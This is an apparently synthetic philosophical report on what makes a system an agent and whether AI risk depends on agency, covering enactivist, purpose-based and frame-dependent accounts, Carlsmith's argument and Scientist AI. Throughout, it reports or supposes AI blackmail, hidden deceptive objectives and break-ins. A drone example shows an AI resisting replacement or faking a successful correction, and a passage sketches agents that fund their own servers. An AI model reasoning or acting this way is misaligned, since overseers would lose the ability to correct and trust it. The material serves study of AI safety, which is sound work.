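The argument for individuality starts with a desk, a lamp and a computer, which form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent got its identity from an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must distinguish themselves from their surroundings, but not that all of them must, so a robot might still be an agent even if people decide where it begins and ends.

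Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. Spending energy can't be the test, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Nor can the forces at work during the event, because gravity and air resistance act in the same way on someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls. The difference is that the diver's own muscles took her from standing on the ground to falling through the air. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, then

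dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, because the system and its environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q is the set of conditions that govern the interaction, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. In the third equation, the system's own state changes one of these conditions, p, over some period T.

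Actions differ from a body's other movements because they are subject to norms, which means they can succeed or fail. An animal looking for food may not find it, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which norms take the place of laws.

The table shows how Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions.

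| Case | Individual | Source of the activity | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each judgment about agency applies to one interaction. The person with the tremor is an agent when she reaches for a cup, and so is the kitten when it crawls towards its mother.

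### How staying alive could create norms

A bacterium's chemistry produces its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together. Barandiaran and colleagues call a system *autonomous* if it is a network of processes like these, in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would eventually stop if isolated. An autonomous system is an agent if it also changes its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain the network.

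On this view, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, regardless of who is observing. The bacterium also determines its own boundary by continually rebuilding it, whereas a Markov blanket can move when a modeller adds a variable. If the bacterium swims towards a chemical it can't use, it makes a mistake by a standard that comes from its own needs. When Levine's rewired thermostat cools a cold room, it fails only by the standard of the people who wanted the room warm.

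This derivation of norms seems too permissive, because it also applies to a candle flame. The flame's heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour fuels the flame, and neither process would last without the other. The flame isn't an agent, because it does nothing to find more wax when the supply runs low. But if a self-maintaining network is enough to create norms, wax is good for the flame in the same sense that sugar is good for the bacterium. Few people would say that the flame has a purpose, so the bacterium's ability to respond to its needs seems to matter at least as much as having them.

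People also have many goals that don't help them survive. Barandiaran and colleagues account for these by allowing the network to be made of things other than chemistry, such as habits or social practices. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a person as a network of habits that sustains itself through what she does. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get an argument right, and by doing so remains a philosopher. On this view, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so artificial systems could also be agents.

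### The language model and the other cases

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models aren't autonomous agents, even when software lets them use tools. A model fails the individuality condition because people build, power and maintain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the text changes constantly, the network only transforms text, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing.

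Asymmetry is the condition the model comes closest to meeting. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without extra software to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs so he can pursue a plan. An agent loop gives a model similar aids. The model can then write a plan, consult it later and change the situation it will respond to next, so it does more than react to a prompt.

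On normativity, they point out that a model often recognises its mistakes only when someone asks about them. This is now weak evidence because, as they also note, developers have built planning and self-checking into reasoning models. Their better argument is that nothing is at stake for the model. A coding agent may find and fix its own error, but the network would have continued to exist even if it hadn't.

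In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) likewise contrast the bacterium with AI systems that pursue "pre-programmed objectives". That phrase fits a chess engine better than a language model, whose developers may not know what goals it has learned. They also compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. The comparison supports their claim that AI lacks full autonomy, but it counts against their claim that AI lacks even basic agency, since such people still act to achieve goals.

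The thermostat, the chess engine and the bare language model fail too. Losing a game, for example, does no harm to a chess engine. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that the enactivist approach can show that some systems containing people are autonomous agents. A firm might qualify, because its staff earn the money that pays them. A group of language models that restarted one another after crashes would have a little of this structure, but it would still depend on someone else to keep the computers on.

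### Imposed purposes and owned ones

Nicholas Shea, who also argued that an agent's goals have to be reasonably coherent, grants AI more than this. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), he argues that AI agents act for purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that people impose those purposes on them, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. He gives the full argument in "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own", a paper in *Mind & Language*.

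Shea thinks the difference remains even when an AI pursues a goal that nobody wanted. People can impose a purpose on a system without intending to, so a system that departs from its instructions isn't necessarily following purposes of its own. Nobody wanted the chest-opening agent to collect spare keys, but it acquired that goal from a reward that people designed, and the keys didn't benefit the agent itself.

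A critic can answer that evolution imposed the bacterium's purposes in much the same way, since no bacterium chose to seek sugar. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the norms in their account depend on what keeps the bacterium going now, not on its history. An identical bacterium formed by chance would need sugar just as much. Shea's own explanation is that purposes arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour, in a way that current AI lacks. He denies that this makes biology special in itself. In his view, AI systems could develop purposes of their own, and he already sees "tiny hints" of this.

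In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane takes the stricter view that a program is an agent only if its goals have meaning without depending on a human's aims. He accepts that AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but calls these "literally meaningless" apart from the aims people gave them. Running past a defender, for example, has a point only because the player is trying to score, and scoring has a point only because he is playing football. A real agent's goals promote things it cares about, and Cochrane thinks living things can care because their minds develop out of the work of keeping their bodies alive.

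The football example shows that a sub-goal may depend on a larger goal for its purpose, but not that the sub-goal stops directing behaviour when the larger goal is gone. The agent that learned to collect keys kept collecting them when there were few chests to open, and anyone predicting its route had to take this into account.

People also act on goals that others give them, as soldiers do when they follow orders. Cochrane could reply that a soldier obeys for reasons of his own, such as loyalty or fear of punishment, while an AI agent has no comparable reasons. That is a real difference, but the people under attack are in the same danger whether or not the attacker has such reasons.

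### Self-generated agency without self-maintenance

"Of its own" can also refer to where a system's abilities come from. In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) call a system *agentic* if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around it, and *agentive* if its abilities arise from within. They compare the two kinds of system on goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and argue that a system is genuinely an agent only if it contains the structures for all five.

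They also propose a design that would do so. It would break large goals into smaller ones, revise its own identity, reason by simulating outcomes in a separately trained world model, and keep learning. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes in his summary, they describe this learning as "continuous and endogenous", with the agent updating its own parameters from experience while in use.

None of this requires the system to keep itself in existence. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, use *agential*, a word easily confused with *agentive*, for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, and so far they count only living things among them. Xing's design could be agentive without being agential if it set its own sub-goals and learned from its mistakes while a company paid for everything it ran on. A bacterium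 is agential even though it doesn't simulate outcomes before it moves.

Xing and colleagues want agentive systems to remain under human oversight, but their proposal to move planning inside the network would make that oversight more difficult. Supervisors can read a plan in a file or remove a step from a workflow, but would find it much harder to do either inside a network. Moving the planning would make little difference to what a system could do to a database.

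### Harm from borrowed goals

A system can be dangerous without having purposes of its own. A heat-seeking missile has none, but it still threatens the pilot it is chasing. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were pursuing a sub-goal of a test that people had set, which made the company no safer. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that people may struggle to predict or control a system that reliably stores a preference for certain states and pursues them in many settings. Such a system's goals can come from someone else.

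*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tries to connect ownership with danger. It argues that a model with true agency could keep a deceptive objective hidden throughout testing, even as the prompts and test conditions changed, whereas a backdoor works only when particular inputs activate it. Such an objective would be a serious danger because it persists, but training could produce a persistent objective in a system that does nothing to maintain itself.

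An AI system could resist being switched off even if it has no purposes of its own. On the utility account, and on any account that allows for planning, almost any goal can give a system a reason to stay on. A drone that people have assigned to deliver pizza has such a reason, because it can't make the delivery if it is switched off.

Defenders can answer that whether a system's purposes are its own affects what it protects, and therefore when it will resist. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to an old drone, which succeeds 80% of the time, and engineers want to replace it with a new one that succeeds 95% of the time. If the old drone cares only about deliveries, it should welcome the replacement, since 0.95 is more than 0.80. If it also values staying in operation at 0.3, then staying is worth 0.80 + 0.30, or 1.10, and it should resist. Engineers can persuade a drone that cares only about deliveries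 by showing that they will be made without it, but they have no similar assurance for a drone that also values staying in operation, because replacement would end that.

The two drones would also respond differently to retraining. The first has a reason to resist any change to its goal, because it would deliver fewer pizzas if delivering them were no longer its goal. The second might accept a new goal if that kept it running. This could make it easier to correct, but it would also have a reason to pretend the correction had worked.

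Self-maintenance also has no end point, unlike a delivery. A drone whose only goal was to deliver one pizza would have no use for its battery afterwards, while a self-maintaining drone would always need to recharge. Its needs might still be modest. A bacterium has to keep its chemistry within a workable range, which is less demanding than gathering as much sugar as possible. But an agent that could foresee shortages might stockpile.

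The weak point in this defence is that a system could also borrow the goal of staying on as an end in itself. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the Claude models that turned to blackmail in fictional dilemmas were imitating stories about AI. If a model learned from fiction that AIs fight to survive, it might do the same even when survival served no other goal. It would then behave like the second drone without meeting any of Barandiaran's conditions.

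The goal may still be harder to remove from a system that has to maintain itself to keep running. Further training nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in those dilemmas. In a self-maintaining system, the same training would work against how it was built, and the tendency might return as the system learned what kept it running.

### Whether to build AI that maintains itself

Shea describes AI that maintains itself and has its own purposes as one path among several. He thinks developers can instead make AI an increasingly powerful tool, while living things remain the only source of purposes. This would avoid conflict between an AI's purposes and people's, though whoever controlled a powerful tool could still use it for bad purposes.

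In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) discuss how to build artificial agents whose values and goals originate in the agents themselves. They want such agents because anything a system knows might be relevant to what it is doing, and it can't search through all of it before every action. An organism has less trouble with this because its needs already make some things matter to it. Machines that physically produce themselves have proved hard to build, so Kiverstein and colleagues favour robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves, as habits do. They suggest using active inference to model such robots.

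The engineering case for self-maintaining AI looks weaker than it did in 2022. Language models in agent loops now complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. These tasks require picking out what is relevant from a lot of material, and the models do this without having to maintain themselves. Self-maintenance might still help a robot that has to work for years without repairs, but its developers would have to weigh that benefit against the difficulty of switching the robot off.

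Self-maintaining AI could also appear without anyone trying to build an artificial organism. Suppose a company lets an AI agent rent its own servers with money it earns from freelance programming. The earnings pay for the servers, the servers run the model, and the model does the work that brings in the earnings. If any one of these processes stopped, the others would too. If the agent looks for new clients whenever its balance is low, it also changes how it interacts with the world in a way that keeps these processes going.

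This agent would come close to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition. It would arguably risk less than a starving bacterium does, because a backup of the model's weights would survive bankruptcy, but the business would still end. If many such agents competed, the ones still running after a few years would mostly be those that had put staying in business first, whatever their original instructions. Developers can prevent this by having people decide how long a system runs, and by paying for it from an account that the system doesn't control.

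## Whether agency is one property, and whether AI risk depends on it

The accounts disagree about almost every test case. The free energy principle covers a stone, while the enactivists' conditions exclude every AI system now in use. Either agency is one thing and most of the accounts are wrong about it, or the word "agency" covers several things. Which of these is true affects the argument that AI is becoming dangerous because it is becoming more agentic.

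### A lens or a natural kind

In *Agency is not a natural kind*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, SJ_Beard argues that agency is a way people look at complicated systems. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than what interests us. Beard models the argument on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit thought that once we know how someone's memories and character connect to those of an earlier person, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent.

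The essay's main concern is that people who treat agents as a natural kind also tend to assume that the kind has an ideal form, usually the utility maximiser. They then see every real agent as an imperfect version of that ideal and expect progress to remove the imperfections.

Several commenters objected. One said the essay's standard was too high, because agency may be as natural as many concepts that biologists use without complaint. This commenter added that many accounts of agency don't involve utility maximisation, so weaknesses in the money-pump argument don't count against them. SJ_Beard partly conceded the first point, replying that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. Another commenter argued that evolution and reinforcement learning both favour systems that pursue goals, which gives the category a basis in nature. A third said companies will build goal-driven AI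 because it makes money, whatever safety researchers think of the concept.

Chai and Railton take a position in between. They call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind" because the capacities support one another. An animal that expects a result, acts, and notices that it was wrong can learn from the mistake and act better next time. This helps explain why the capacities usually occur together in animals. A machine can more easily have some of them without the others. A chess engine, for example, plans further ahead than any person but can't decide to start a game. Someone who sees one sign of agency in an animal can reasonably expect others, but the same inference is risky with AI. This is the most useful part of the essay's warning, and it holds whether or not agency is a natural kind.

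As Gardner and Baulin complain, words like "beliefs" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to a description of what a neural network computes, but these words are useful for prediction because they leave that detail out.

### Choosing a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that judging whether a system is an agent requires first making some choices. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran's, and argue that judging whether a system meets each one requires a choice.

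- *An agent has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it.
- *It is the source of its actions.* A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be. But Kenton's procedure for finding agents gives different answers depending on which variables the analyst includes.
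- *It has a goal.* One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room to be at 20°C. Ruling this out takes a principle about which goals are meaningful.
- *It adapts.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes. Either fact could settle whether it adapts.

Together, these choices make up a *reference frame*. A language model in an agent loop doesn't adapt during a task if the frame includes only the network and counts only changes to its weights as adaptation. But if the frame also includes the files and notes the model works with, it adapts within seconds.

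Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, although they also suggest that researchers could look for principles for choosing one. Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger is at rest relative to her train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, but for someone standing on the track, the speed relative to the ground is the one that matters. Similarly, if engineers want to know whether an AI system will find a way around a block, they should draw the boundary around everything that could help it do so, including its notes and any other models it can contact. Abel and colleagues don't yet have an exact rule, as physicists do, for converting results from one frame to another.

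Timaite and Castelle take a more radical view in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another rather than a property of systems, and that it makes no sense to say a model has more or less of it. They cite a study in which some people saw a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. They also warn that companies could escape blame by persuading the public that their products are agents.

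This is a good account of responsibility, which a court can reassign without changing the code. It doesn't help an engineer predict what the code will do, because a program that looks for another route when someone blocks the first will do so whether people call it an agent or a tool.

### A profile in five dimensions

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Dung, replaces the question of whether something is an agent with five questions of degree. The descriptions of the dimensions below are his. He comments only briefly on chess programs and chatbots, so most of the two profiles is this report's application of his criteria.

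| Dimension | Chess engine | Language model in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| *Goal-directedness*: seeks certain states in many situations and, at a higher level, chooses actions by the value of their outcomes | High, but only on the board | At least minimal, and higher when it compares plans by their likely results |
| *Autonomy*: starts its own activity and, at a higher level, relies on what it has learned and develops new goals | None, if it waits for someone to give it a position | Some, since one instruction can start hours of work |
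| *Efficacy*: affects the world without someone else's help | Low, since it changes only a game | High for files and websites, lower if a person must approve each step |
| *Planning*: has learned that some steps are useful for later ones | None by this criterion if programmers wrote all its rules, some if it learned by playing | Considerable, especially after reinforcement learning on long tasks |
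| *Acting for reasons*: has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and revise them | None | Unclear, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that drive it |

On this scheme, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The looped model may not have more agency than the engine, because the engine pursues checkmate more consistently than the model pursues most of its tasks. So the two may have no overall ranking, even though the model can do far more harm.

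The planning criterion, which Dung takes from Butlin, is the least convincing for safety questions, because a hand-coded search can be as flexible as a learned one. A profile of a system's capacities is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is an agent, mainly because the profile shows which capacity a developer could take away. For example, requiring approval for each step lowers a model's efficacy but leaves its planning intact.

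### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives one of the most explicit arguments for catastrophe from AI agents. The table paraphrases its six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The other columns show which premises need the AI to be an agent, and the least demanding account of agency that would be enough for those premises.

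| Premise | Needs an AI agent? | Weakest sufficient account |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, plans towards objectives, and understands what power over people would allow | Yes | Intentional stance |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems | No, this is about people | None |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | Yes | Intentional stance, applied to every situation the systems will meet |
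| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | Yes | The same |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Yes | Causal account |
| 6. That would be an existential catastrophe | No, this is a value judgement | None |

The utility account is weaker than any of these, but it also covers rocks, so it contributes nothing to the argument. Carlsmith's definition of planning involves making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world, which seems to require a particular inner mechanism. The argument doesn't need that mechanism, because a system that reliably behaves like a planner is just as dangerous if it works in some other way. In a later report on scheming, Carlsmith himself describes the relevant systems as ones whose behaviour we can predict well by treating them as pursuing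 goals.

Premise 5 requires more because people would fight back. Suppose a system has a habit of renting servers with stolen payment cards. Once banks block the cards, the habit no longer works, just as the rewired thermostat can no longer warm the room. A system that adapts when its actions fail would look for other ways to pay. A system with only the habit could still do great damage before anyone noticed, but it is unlikely to overcome determined opposition permanently.

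No premise requires consciousness, a Markov blanket or purposes of the system's own. Showing that language models don't "really" have goals therefore doesn't refute the argument, unless it also shows that they won't act as if they did. The premises about what people will build and how hard it is to build safely are better targets for criticism. The argument also needs all six of its premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 26% likely.

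Dung reaches a similar view about which kinds of agency matter. He thinks goal-directedness is necessary for power-seeking, long-term planning is probably necessary for disempowering humanity, and autonomy and efficacy make both more dangerous. But removing autonomy and efficacy would not eliminate the risk, because a system that can only produce text might deceive people into acting for it. He leaves open whether acting for reasons matters. A system that can revise its goals may be harder to predict, but it might also decide against seeking power.

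### Losing control without an AI agent

People could also lose control to systems that have no goals. Suppose banks use a model to predict the towns where businesses will fail, and stop lending there. Without loans, more businesses in those towns fail. The next model learns from these failures and predicts even more. Neither model tries to ruin the towns, and both may be accurate.

Now suppose that the banks have dismissed the loan officers who knew the towns, and that hospitals, courts and electricity grids have also replaced experienced staff with models. Nobody understands how the models reach their decisions or remembers how to do the work without them. Switching the models off would then do too much harm for people to risk it, even if the models did nothing to resist.

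Developers could search these models for hidden goals and find none. It would help to keep staff who can do the work, give people a way to appeal against decisions, and test what happens when a model is unavailable. This route is less alarming than Carlsmith's in that nothing opposes people who try to regain control. But it is easier to miss, since each step may save money and improve average results.

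Deliberate misuse doesn't require an AI agent either. Someone who wants to build a weapon can act on that goal themselves and ask the AI only for knowledge.

### An AI designed not to be an agent

If agency is a large part of the danger, developers could try to build powerful AI that lacks agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but not act.

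The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about the causes of what people have observed, and weights each theory by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. An *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and gives the probability of Y, averaged over the theories by weight. Suppose one theory has a weight of 80% and implies that a new drug is harmless, and another has a weight of 20% and implies a 50% chance of serious harm. The weighted average chance of serious harm is 10%. If the system checks the actions of other AI agents and blocks any with more than a 1% chance of harm, it would block an agent from giving the drug. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

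Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency has three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence, very little ability to affect the world, and no goal-directedness. In their example, a program that sorts images into classes has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does have one if the training artificially counts one class twice as much as another.

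The other accounts don't all agree that such a system is not an agent.

- On the *intentional stance*, it might be one. The best way to predict its answers may be to assume that it has beliefs and wants to report them accurately. That would make it an agent with a fairly harmless goal.
- On the *learned-optimiser* account, the answer depends on how it finds its theories. If it searches internally for theories that score well, it fits Hubinger's definition of an optimiser, although it isn't searching for ways to change the world.
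- On *active inference*, it perceives but doesn't act. If it also ranks experiments by how much they would teach, it has the curiosity half of expected free energy, and people do the acting.
- On the *enactivist* account, it is not an agent, because nothing it does keeps it going.

The *causal* account is the most revealing, because under it, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how people phrase their questions. Suppose depositors read a system's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it says 10%, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it says 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, and the one the system gives determines whether the bank is likely to survive. The forecast now depends on its own effects, which brings the system close to being an agent. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask for the chance that the bank would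 fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. Depositors' reactions then make no difference, and there is one right answer.

It is harder to say whether the system would stay that way. Bengio and colleagues propose restarting it for each question so that it can't carry a goal from one to the next. They also argue that a theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than one without, and that ten extra bits would make its prior probability 1,024 times lower. This gives the ideal system some protection against a hidden agenda, but a real system would be a neural network that only approximates the ideal. When they made the proposal, researchers had tried the main method only on theories short enough for small networks to generate.

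The easiest way to lose the safety Scientist AI offers is to put it in a loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could keep asking it what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and feed back the result. The same kind of loop turns a bare language model into a system that completes tasks, and companies have eagerly built such systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy refuse dangerous questions, along with security and laws. Scientist AI would therefore remain a non-agent only as long as the people running it wanted to keep it that way or someone else could make them.

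### Whether researchers see schemers that aren't there

The other practical question is how to study agents without seeing agency that isn't there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim used his longest "sentence", of 16 signs, to beg for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

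Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In the famous story of GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In other studies, researchers told a model both to pursue a goal at all costs and to shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend would waver in the same way, and nobody would find that threatening.

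They also compare a language model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly but is unlikely to hurt anyone after the show. The comparison works less well for a model in an agent loop, which may not be able to tell whether its situation is real. If it plays a blackmailer and has a working email account, it can send a threat to an actual person.

They anticipate several replies. One is that the apes' abilities stayed much the same while AI's are growing quickly, so waiting for perfect experiments could be dangerous. They accept this, but think researchers have sacrificed too much rigour for speed. Another is that models write openly in their reasoning about deceiving people. They call this suggestive, but note that this reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. A third is that a model capable of scheming is a risk whether or not it is inclined to scheme. They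 answer that people can tell a fully compliant model what to do, which is less reassuring if those people are criminals.

The most important reply is that scheming could be catastrophic, so we should act on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues object that the stakes shouldn't affect how we judge the evidence. Both sides can be right, because judging evidence and deciding what to do are separate steps. If a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a safeguard that prevents it, the safeguard is worth buying even at a 1% chance of disaster, so we can justify it without exaggerating the risk.

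Some research has since met these standards better. Højmark's experiments on reward-seeking compared copies of a model with opposite beliefs, which is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The Hugging Face break-in is an anecdote and can't show how often such things happen, but it took place outside a fictional scenario.

### Descriptions that come true

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. SJ_Beard uses this story to show that imagining an agent can make people more careful, and adds that doing so didn't change how the uranium behaved. A language model, however, learns from what people write, so if people constantly describe AI as a ruthless maximiser, a model may learn that this is how an AI behaves.

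In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues give direct evidence that descriptions of AI in training data affect a model's behaviour. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding more artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

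These models were small, and they were trained on stories of bad and good behaviour, not theories of agency. The experiment doesn't show that discussing utility maximisers in particular does harm, or how large the effect would be in a leading model with much more training after the first stage. But its result fits Kutasov's finding that stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail in Claude models.

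Researchers don't have to stop writing about dangerous agents for this reason, because developers choose their models' training data. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment from the first stage of training. Developers could add more accounts of AI behaving well, or leave out some of the worst stories about AI. But if they left out too much, a model with no training data about deceptive AI could be worse at helping people detect it.
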